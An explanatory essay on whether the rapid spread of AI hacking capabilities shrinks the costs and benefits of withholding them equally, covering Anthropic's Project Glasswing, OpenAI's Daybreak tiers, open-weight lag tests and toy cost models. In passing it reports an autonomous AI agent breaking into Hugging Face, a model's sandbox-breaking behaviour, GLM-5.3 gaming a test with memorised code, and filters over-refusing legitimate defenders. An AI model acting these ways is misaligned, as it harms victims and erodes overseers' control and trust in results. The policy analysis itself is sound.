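# Does the rapid spread of AI capabilities shrink the costs and the benefits of withholding them equally?

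## What is withheld, from whom, and how does the capability spread anyway?

An AI developer withholds a capability when it temporarily keeps the general public from using something its model can already do. It may deny access to everyone outside the company, or it may offer *vetted access*, which limits use to people and organisations it has approved. The main cases of 2026 concern computer security, where the skill of finding software flaws is as useful to attackers as to the people who fix them.

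### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

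Anthropic gave the model to members of Project Glasswing, which it set up for the purpose. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Members were to use the model defensively, to scan and repair their own code and open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

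Anthropic presented the restriction as a way to gain time, not to keep the capability out of the world for good. It expected others to have such capabilities before long, including some not committed to using them safely, and wanted the owners of important software to repair it first. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described what the company had given defenders as "a window of time".

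On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems. Each had to meet security requirements, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on the code of most partners could affect more than 100 million people. In the same announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By that estimate, the roughly 200 members in June were a very small share of those with a legitimate use.

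On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Glasswing members Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. When a Fable user asks about a blocked area of cybersecurity or biology, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said that this happened in under 5 percent of sessions on average and that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*.

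Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, and the company responded by disabling them for all customers (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). By 21 August Mythos 5 was running inside Claude Security, a product that scans a business customer's code and proposes repairs. The customer receives the list of flaws and the patches but cannot ask the model for an attack.

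Since 6 October, security workers have been able to apply directly for Mythos-class models under the three tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Even an individual bug hunter on a paid plan can qualify for the lowest tier. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocks about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity requests than the previous version by Anthropic's count, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

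In April, Anthropic was withholding an entire model, including its ordinary programming skills, even from people with no interest in hacking. From June, except during the weeks of the suspension, Anthropic let anyone pay to use a model but withheld certain answers.

### OpenAI's verified defenders

OpenAI started with a wider group than its rival Anthropic. It had opened a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and on 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, it said it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI denied that it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposed to rely on identity checks and objective criteria, and to automate them over time. The contrast with Anthropic was weaker for GPT-5.4-Cyber,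 the variant with the fewest restrictions, which OpenAI released first to a limited set of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

At first, approved users mostly gained permission to make requests that the public model refuses. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber in May for defenders of critical infrastructure, it said it had trained the model mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than the public GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the three levels of access with a single published vulnerability. The public version refuses to provide a working demonstration of the attack and offers a harmless substitute, such as a tool that checks which software version is installed. The version for verified defenders provides the demonstration but declines to run it against a live target, which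 GPT-5.5-Cyber does.

In August OpenAI set up two tiers of access under a programme named Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around its general models, and Daybreak Red provides models trained specially for security work. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from OpenAI's own test of requests for advanced techniques, such as chaining several exploits together. The completion rate was 1.5 percent for the public GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.0 percent for the same model under Daybreak Blue and 95.0 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber under Daybreak Red. The test measures how often a model complies with a request, so it is poor evidence about skill, but it does show that a Blue member who needs this kind of help is hardly better off than a member of the public.

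GPT-6 Cyber, announced on 5 November, also differs from the public model in skill. OpenAI reported that it beat GPT-6 Astra, its general flagship, on most security tasks, including those that Astra attempted without refusing. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", one level above the "High" rating of GPT-5.6-Cyber, and says that it found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) quotes the company as offering the model to "select Daybreak Red customers" and "expanding access over time", so some customers whom OpenAI has approved for its upper tier are still waiting for it.

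The two companies' tiers compare as follows.

| Tier | Who can apply | What approval opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on paid plans | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a suspected flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users; the US government takes part in the review | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
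| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations doing authorised work | General models without the outer filters, for defensive work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | The same groups, for advanced research and testing | Models trained for security, for finding flaws and building exploits |

### How the capability gets out

A developer controls only its own models. *Diffusion* happens when an equivalent capability arrives from another source. For example, a rival may develop it independently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview in British government tests within a month of the Glasswing announcement, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported. Someone may also train a new model on an existing model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has been trying to stop others from distilling Claude.

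The route that matters most for misuse is the *open-weight model*. A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that computes with them. Customers of Anthropic or OpenAI normally send their requests to a service the company controls, so the company can check identities, filter requests and close accounts. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and no one can recall the copies once people have downloaded them. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately, without any filter, and can retrain it until it stops refusing requests.

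Some security researchers, whom the restrictions should help, complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue already put them behind attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards stripped out. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays this from TechCrunch's reporting and doesn't measure how good the attackers' models are, so it shows little more than that some researchers have this complaint.

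The *lag*, L, is the time between when a developer could have released a capability and when a given group can get an equivalent elsewhere. Outsiders rarely know the date when the developer could have released it. For Mythos Preview, the announcement on 7 April is a reasonable stand-in, though many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

The words "to a given group" are needed because one event can end the wait for some people but not others. A verified defender could soon use GPT-5.5 for much of what Glasswing members were doing with Mythos Preview, but an unverified programmer who asked it for an exploit was refused. A criminal without a convincing false identity faced the same refusal, at least until a comparable open-weight model appeared or someone found a way around the filters. Mythos Preview therefore has no single L, and an argument that uses one figure for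 both attackers and defenders assumes that they wait equally long, which needs checking.

### Two losses for the people left out

The *exclusion cost*, C(L), is what people without access lose when the lag is L. It has two parts.

The first cost of withholding is that defenders lose some use of the model. A hospital's software supplier that cannot scan its code with the best model leaves flaws unfound, and a defender who cannot get a working demonstration of an attack is less sure that a repair holds. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes high refusal rates for many cyber defenders across the leading models, and OpenAI concedes that its filters can block legitimate defensive work. Defenders also go without the access they need while they wait for approval. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications in two weeks but says that reviews are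 currently taking longer because of demand. These losses do not depend on what anyone else has. The supplier would have missed the same scans if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to no one.

The second part is unequal treatment, which arises only when some people get the capability and others with a comparable claim do not. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, had Mythos Preview from the first day, while competitors outside the programme had no access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models now counts as a competitive advantage alongside talent, data and infrastructure, and reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for a place.

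Formal criteria change this complaint without removing it. A small testing firm that lacks the usual industry credentials must have been a registered business for at least a year to get Red Team Access, so a competent firm founded eight months ago has to wait. Firms can also be refused on grounds that waiting won't change. An October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, and calls for more caution towards firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An honest firm in a country where that risk is high may have no obvious way to qualify.

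The two parts, forgone use and unequal treatment, can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic let in its first 50 or so partners, less use was forgone than if nobody outside the company had access to the model. Outsiders benefited too, since a repaired Linux kernel protects everyone who runs Linux. But the same decision created the unequal treatment. A developer could end that inequality by shutting everyone out, but this would help hardly any of the outsiders find more flaws. So answering one complaint need not answer the other. For example, an excluded firm may benefit from the partners' repairs and still have lost a contract to one of them.

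### "They will have it soon anyway"

Diffusion gives one reason to discount the benefits of withholding and another to discount its costs. The first is that attackers will have the capability soon anyway. This bears on the *safety value* of withholding, B(L), which is the harm that withholding prevents, rather than postpones, when the lag is L. If a criminal gang makes an attack in October instead of April, and the victim is no better protected, the restriction has delayed the harm by six months without preventing any of it. The delay counts towards B(L) only if something happens during it, such as a repair, that makes the later attack fail or do less damage.

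The second is that those excluded will soon have the capability anyway. This bears on C(L), and it is a natural reassurance for a developer to give. A firm that can buy an equivalent in October has lost six months of use and spent them behind its competitors, which sounds much milder than losing the tool for good.

Both arguments start from the same forecast, but they cancel out only if they are equally strong. Otherwise, the speed of diffusion can change whether a developer should withhold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rivals would take a year to catch up, and that withholding would prevent 10 units of harm and cause 5 to the people excluded. Rivals then turn out to need only three months. If both quantities fall by three quarters, to 2.5 and 1.25, withholding still does twice as much good as harm. If the prevented harm falls to 1 while the harm to the excluded falls to 1.25, the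 developer should release. If defenders make their most valuable repairs in the first weeks, the prevented harm might fall only to 8 while the harm to the excluded still falls to 1.25, and the case for withholding becomes stronger.

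## What would it take for the costs and benefits to shrink equally?

When the invented rivals needed three months instead of a year, withholding stayed worthwhile in the case where both quantities fell by three quarters. That case is an instance of *equal shrinkage*, the claim that a shorter lag cuts safety value and exclusion cost by the same fraction. If L₀ is the lag the developer first expected, equal shrinkage means that

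B(L) / B(L₀) = C(L) / C(L₀), for every L shorter than L₀.

The costs and benefits shrink equally if B(L), the total benefit of withholding for a lag of L weeks, equals k × C(L), where C(L) is the total cost and k is a constant. Assume both totals are sums of weekly amounts, with withholding preventing b(t) of harm in week t and costing people without access c(t). If B = kC holds for lags of both nine and ten weeks, subtracting the first equation from the second gives b(10) = k × c(10). The same is true for every other week, so equal shrinkage requires the weekly benefit to stay in constant proportion to the weekly cost for the whole period.

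The weekly costs and benefits of withholding a model don't have to be steady. Both could halve every month, for example. But it is hard to see why they would shrink at the same rate. The harm that a week of delay prevents depends largely on how fast people write and install repairs, while the cost to people without access depends on what they wanted the model for and when they wanted it.

### Harm prevented and harm postponed

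B(L) counts only the harm that withholding prevents, so a week of delay may add nothing to it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two criminal gangs each extort one victim a week, doing 5 units of harm each time, through a flaw in a program that its maker will retire in week 80 whatever happens. The first gang will continue until the program is retired. If withholding stops it from starting until week 52, it loses 52 weeks of extortion that it can't make up, so withholding prevents 260 units of harm. The second gang has a list of 20 victims and stops when it reaches the end. Withholding only delays the 100 units of harm it does, because even if it starts in week 52, it finishes in week 72, before the program is retired.

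If defenders repair 12 of the 20 victims' systems before the second gang starts, withholding does prevent 60 units. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between the first model with a dangerous capability and the wide availability of that capability an "adaptation buffer". She thinks blocking access indefinitely is the wrong goal, because the cost of reproducing a given level of performance falls fast once someone has reached it. Some of her suggestions for using the buffer, such as teaching infrastructure operators about the attacks to come and planning how to recover from them, don't require the withheld model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses "adaptation" to mean any reduction in the harm expected from a given level of diffusion.

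A delay can also prevent harm without any preparation, if the person who would have caused it loses interest. Some American states make gun buyers wait between 3 and 14 days. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* cites research indicating that these waiting periods may reduce firearm suicides, but finding limited evidence that they reduce firearm homicides. A few days may be enough for an impulse to pass but not enough to derail a plan. Hackers presumably also differ in how long they are willing to wait.

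Some people would object that postponing harm is worth something in itself. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey 2026), a mathematical model of when a developer should release an AI model's weights, includes this value by discounting future harm at an illustrative rate of 35 percent a year. At that rate, postponing 100 units of harm by a year is worth about 30 units, and postponing it by 13 weeks is worth about 8, or 28 percent as much. At a more ordinary rate of 5 percent, the two delays are worth about 4.9 and 1.2 units, so the shorter delay is still worth roughly a quarter as much. Because the value of postponement is nearly proportional to the length of the delay, someone who credits postponement will find equal shrinkage more plausible than someone who counts only prevention.

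The same test applies to people who are denied access. A student who learns exploit development in July instead of April mostly gets the same benefit later, but a testing firm that loses a contract in May because its competitor had the better model will not get that contract back in July.

### Cutting the lag from 52 weeks to 13

Suppose a developer expects a lag of 52 weeks and then learns that a rival will catch up in 13. The table shows three ways safety value could depend on the lag, and three ways exclusion cost could depend on it. All the numbers are illustrative.

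| Quantity | How it depends on the lag L | Left when L falls from 52 weeks to 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit: stopping steady weekly misuse | Proportional to L | 25% |
| Benefit: preparation with diminishing returns | Proportional to 1 − e^(−L/8) | About 80% |
| Benefit: all-or-nothing preparation that takes 16 weeks | Zero below 16 weeks, full from then on | 0% |
| Cost: steady weekly loss | Proportional to L | 25% |
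| Cost: a need that expires in week 6 | Zero if access comes before then, full otherwise | 100% |
| Cost: an affront that does not depend on duration | The same for any exclusion, however short | 100% |

The first gang fits the first row. In the second row, defenders make the most valuable repairs first, and each week they remove about 12 percent of the remaining preventable harm. They have removed 80 percent of it by week 13 and take the other 39 weeks to remove the rest. The third row might describe a bank that has to replace a whole payment system before any of its customers are safer.

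In an emergency, the need for a model can expire before access is granted. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and the company's response team had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. Commey recounts that commercial models refused requests containing real attack commands, so the team used an open-weight model on its own machines. Without such a model, getting permission to use a commercial one after 13 weeks would have been as useless for stopping that attack as getting it after 52.

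Only one of the nine ways to pair a benefit in the table with a cost, steady misuse with a steady loss, gives equal fractions. If preparation has diminishing returns and the loss is steady, the ratio of benefit to cost more than triples when the lag shrinks. If steady misuse is paired with an expiring need, the ratio falls to a quarter of what it was.

Actual costs will be a mixture, which can match the benefit at one lag by coincidence. Suppose 74 percent of the original exclusion cost comes from needs that expire in week 6 and 26 percent from a steady loss. With a 13-week lag, about 80 percent of the cost remains, and so does about 80 percent of the benefit if preparation has diminishing returns. But with a 26-week lag, 96 percent of the benefit and 87 percent of the cost remain, and with a 4-week lag, 39 percent of the benefit and 2 percent of the cost remain. One match is little evidence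 of equal shrinkage, because equal shrinkage has to hold at every shorter lag.

In published models of early access for defenders, benefits and costs also follow different curves. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical laboratory that gives its new AI model to defenders immediately and to attackers some weeks later. The laboratory aims to maximise defenders' welfare minus a delay cost, which grows by the same amount every week. A patch protects nobody until defenders have found the flaw and built, tested and shipped the patch. Protection then spreads evenly across users over nine weeks, a figure based on the average time software companies take to fix a flaw. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best delay in the paper's model is 24 weeks. That delay costs 1.2 units, and defenders gain 3.48 compared with immediate public release.

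The model used by Landolt and colleagues allowed a window of up to 48 weeks and found that 24 was best, which could not happen if the costs and benefits shrank equally. If the benefit were always the same multiple of the cost, every additional week would raise the laboratory's payoff or every additional week would lower it, so the best window would be 48 weeks or none. The figure of 24 weeks itself deserves little weight, because Landolt and colleagues estimated what each AI model can do from a panel of five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, and deliberately picked a delay cost from the range that puts the best window somewhere in the middle. But if the curves were proportional, no delay cost would have put it there.

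Commey derives the chance that selected defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. If defenders deploy at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ, and the public release comes at time τ, the chance is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With Commey's illustrative rates of 2.5 a year for defenders and 0.95 for attackers, shortening the window from 52 weeks to 13 lowers this chance from 70 percent to 42, leaving 60 percent of it. The model's delay cost is proportional to the length of the window, so it falls to 25 percent of its original value. With slow defenders and fast attackers (rates of 0.5 and 4), the same shortening lowers the chance from 11 percent to 7.5. About 68 percent of it remains, a larger fraction than before, but the chance was already small. So a benefit may keep most of its value and still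 be too small to justify withholding anything.

These calculations treat the curves as fixed, but the deadline can change them. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) examines how long a public body should keep a newly found flaw secret so that the vendor can patch it. In the paper's model, vendors usually patch later than would be best for society, and the public body shortens the protected period to hurry them. A longer period doesn't always produce a better patch. If defenders respond to a rival's progress in the same way, 13 weeks with a known deadline may produce more repairs than the first 13 weeks of an unhurried year. The comparison is imperfect because vendors know the public body's deadline but can only guess when a rival will release its model.

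Early warning also changes how much defenders benefit from a given lag. Toner points out that better forecasts of a capability lengthen the buffer, because people can begin to prepare before the model exists. If a defender needs 16 weeks to prepare and partial preparation is useless, a 13-week lag provides no benefit. With four weeks' notice before the lag starts, the defender has 17 weeks and gets the full benefit.

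### Why fractions are easier to compare than harm and unfairness

We can test whether the costs and benefits shrink equally without deciding how many lost contracts are as bad as one hacked hospital. The test compares two fractions, one of harm over harm and one of exclusion over exclusion, so the units cancel. Each quantity only needs a scale with a true zero. Celsius and Fahrenheit lack one, so 20°C looks like twice 10°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* therefore treats "n times as warm" as meaningless on such scales.

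Harm prevented has a natural zero, since a developer that withholds nothing prevents nothing. Unfairness is also zero when nobody is excluded, but it is less clear that one unfair act can be a quarter as unfair as another. Perhaps people can only rank unfair acts from bad to worse. If so, it is neither true nor false that the unfair part of C(L) has fallen by three quarters, or that it has shrunk as much as the benefits. This problem comes before the question of whether duration affects unfairness at all.

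Deciding whether to withhold requires a common unit for harm and exclusion, or at least some way of ranking amounts of one against amounts of the other. Let r be the number of units of harm that are as bad as one unit of exclusion. The developer should then withhold if B is greater than r × C. If B and C shrink equally, the decision is the same at 13 weeks as at 52, whatever the value of r. Much of the claim's appeal is that a developer that had once judged withholding to be right would not have to reconsider whenever a rival made progress, and would never have to specify r.

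Even if the cost and benefit shrink unequally, the developer sometimes doesn't need a value for r. If 80 percent of the benefit and 25 percent of the cost remain, a restriction that was justified at 52 weeks is still justified. But if 25 percent of the benefit and all of the cost remain, the restriction is still justified only if the benefit was originally more than four times the cost, and nobody can check that without a value for r.

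There may be no common scale for measuring the costs and the benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses pairs of options where neither is better, but they aren't equally good either. In the philosopher Joseph Raz's example, someone is choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. If the two careers were exactly equal in value, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, yet it doesn't seem to. The entry also describes James Griffin's idea that enough of one value may outrank any amount of another. Suppose that preventing a national blackout outranks any amount of commercial unfairness, but preventing the theft of a few databases does not. Cutting both the costs and the benefits of withholding to a quarter could then reverse the verdict, because the remaining safety value may no longer be enough to outrank the unfairness.

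### Fixed costs can reverse the verdict

If B and C share a common unit, r is constant (and absorbed into the units of C), and both quantities shrink to the same fraction s of their old values, then B − C also shrinks to s times its old value but keeps its sign.

A restriction also has a fixed cost to set up and run, however long it lasts. The developer has to build identity checks, train filters and negotiate with partners. Suppose, again for illustration, that the benefit is 5 units a week, the loss to those excluded is 3 units a week, and the fixed cost is 26 units.

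| Lag | Benefit, B | Loss to the excluded, C | B − C | After the fixed cost of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 weeks | 260 | 156 | 104 | 78 |
| 26 weeks | 130 | 78 | 52 | 26 |
| 13 weeks | 65 | 39 | 26 | 0 |
| 8 weeks | 40 | 24 | 16 | −10 |

Withholding breaks even at a lag of 13 weeks. If the lag is shorter, the developer should release, even though the benefit of withholding is still five thirds of the loss to the people excluded.

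If the 26 units for identity checks were included in C, 65 of the 182 units of cost would be left at 13 weeks. That is 36 percent of the cost, against 25 percent of the benefit, so the two would not shrink equally. Including them in C doesn't change whether the restriction is worthwhile, but the timing of the spending can. Once the developer has built the checks, it can't recover their cost by lifting the restriction, so if it learns of a faster rival in the second month, it has no reason to count the 26 units again. A developer that uses the same checks for three models can assign a third of their cost to each, which lowers the break-even point from 13 weeks to a little over 4.

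Fixed costs can also be risks. Commey lists three that would cause one-time losses: a break-in at the provider, political capture of whoever controls access, and a service failure that hits all users together. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions: lasting controlled access, a period for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Controlled access was best in 25.8 percent of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for one-time losses, and in 12.7 percent of those in the highest quarter. Going from the slowest to the fastest attackers had almost the same effect, lowering its share from 25.3 percent to 12.9 percent. Commey chose the ranges instead of estimating them, so these shares are not probabilities. But they suggest that the size of one-time losses could matter about as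 much as the speed of diffusion.

### Separate lags for attackers and excluded users

So far, L has stood for the lag of both attackers and excluded users, but the two groups may wait different lengths of time. If their lags are L_A and L_U, the benefit of withholding is B(L_A) and the cost is C(L_U). Even if the benefit and cost each accrue at a steady weekly rate, they shrink equally only if both lags fall by the same fraction.

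Suppose again that each week of withholding prevents 5 units of harm and deprives legitimate users of 3 units of benefit, with no fixed cost. Both lags start at 52 weeks. If a rival sells an equivalent to ordinary customers after 13 weeks, while attackers wait 26 weeks for an open-weight version, withholding prevents 130 units of harm and deprives legitimate users of 39 units of benefit. If the lags are swapped, attackers get the capability after 13 weeks, perhaps by stealing it, while a small hospital waits 26 weeks for a product it can legally buy and knows how to run. Withholding then prevents 65 units of harm but deprives legitimate users of 78 units of benefit, so the developer should have released. The weekly rates are the same in both cases, so the verdict changes only because attackers get the capability first.

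Different actors reach the same capability at different times partly because they have different budgets. As training methods improve, a given level of performance takes less computing power, so a developer with a moderate budget can later train a model with a capability that the biggest spender reached first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls this the access effect. For people who don't train models, the wait depends on what others sell, publish or fail to protect.

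In the main version of Commey's model, sophisticated attackers wait an average of about 1.05 years for a substitute and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years. On those assumptions, withholding delays defenders longer than the attackers it targets. Other assumptions reverse this. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, and immediate release would then give attackers 3.7 times as much additional capability after a year as it gives defenders. Waiting times also differ among attackers. Opportunists without money or skill may have almost no way to get a substitute until someone makes one public, so a restriction that barely slows a state agency may stop them completely. Commey lists the times that sophisticated attackers and defenders need to find a substitute among the quantities that nobody has yet measured.

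## How soon does an equivalent arrive, and who gets it first?

Several organisations have measured how many months pass before an open-weight model does as well on security tests as the best closed models, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls. This delay is a proxy for how long real attackers wait for a substitute, which nobody has measured.

### The British comparison of July 2026

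The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. The Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) released GLM-5.2 in June.

The first test consisted of 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and attacks on websites. AISI judged that 18 needed a technical background but little security experience, 25 needed one to three years of security experience, 19 needed three to ten years, and 8 needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier.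 DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro also matched the same models when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens.

The second test, "The Last Ones", simulated an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

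AISI concluded that open models trail by 4 to 7 months on cyber skills, compared with the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The older figure comes from internal tests, and two models are a small sample, so the evidence that the gap is narrowing is weaker than the evidence that it is short.

The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with $850 could buy ten full-length attempts with Opus 4.5 or about 18 with GLM-5.2, and more attempts can partly make up for a lower chance of success in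 each.

AISI lists several limits. It did not tune the open models for the tests, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The simulated network has no human defenders or defensive software, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI also gives the network results less weight than the short-task results because it has fewer networks than tasks, and a model that stalls on a network may lack hacking skill or may have lost track of a long task.

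The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, reached a similar result for GLM-5.2. It put the model's cyber skills level with Opus 4.6, from February, but its overall ability level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind overall, while AISI found it only five months behind on the short security tasks. The lag in general ability can therefore overstate how long a hacking capability stays scarce.

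None of these comparisons involved catching up with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February or earlier, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, similarly warned about using the old lag to predict the next one.

### Did GLM-5.3 catch up with Mythos Preview?

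On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights would then come out around 28 August, 143 days after Mythos Preview was announced.

A month later Anthropic said that models as capable as Mythos Preview had arrived. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) bases this claim on tests of whether GLM-5.3 could build a complete attack without help. One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model has to turn 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance alone could easily produce (Kumari, 2026,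 *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports the scores). On a second benchmark, Anthropic's own, GLM-5.3 took control of the program in 4 of 100 tasks, none of which GLM-5.2 or Opus 4.6 had managed.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers come to see open models as dangerous, so its claim needs outside support, and it has some. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Four months before August is April, the month of Mythos Preview. Japan's AI Safety Institute published a test on 30 October and found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at developing attack code, as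 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported. This agrees with Z.ai's own claim, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI's estimate suggests otherwise. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open models on Epoch's index of cyber capability, level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, which would be January or February, before Mythos Preview. Both findings could be right. Anthropic's evidence is mostly about building exploits, and a model can catch up on that while still lagging in other security work, which may include long attacks. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios with many dependent stages, and it completed three at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

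Irregular also found a reason to distrust some scores. It asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code, and memorised code from training contributed to the answer in about 80 percent of the successful runs it examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that has memorised the original code can detect the changes, but it couldn't do this with a bank's private software. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too, so the finding matters more for how useful these models are in practice than for which of them is ahead.

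By 9 November, the testing company Vals had also compared a restricted model directly with an open-weight one, using two simulated company networks it had built. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* relays a Wired article about the test. A version of GPT-6 Sol that OpenAI offers only to vetted users achieved about 81 percent of the goals, and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73 percent. In the harder scenario, where the model had to break into one company to reach another, GPT-6 Sol achieved 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek achieved 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol.

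Two weeks later the Israeli firm A Security published a test in which open models came out ahead. It built new web applications with planted flaws, so no model could have seen them in training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws in every run, and GLM-5.3 found 86 percent per run, matching the best of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* notes that A Security's cost figures omit parts of a full scan. The test covers only websites and includes no Anthropic model.

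These November results compare models available at the same time, so they don't measure the lag in months. They suggest that by then someone without approval could do most of what a vetted user could in this kind of test, though less of it in long attacks.

### The forecasts made in spring

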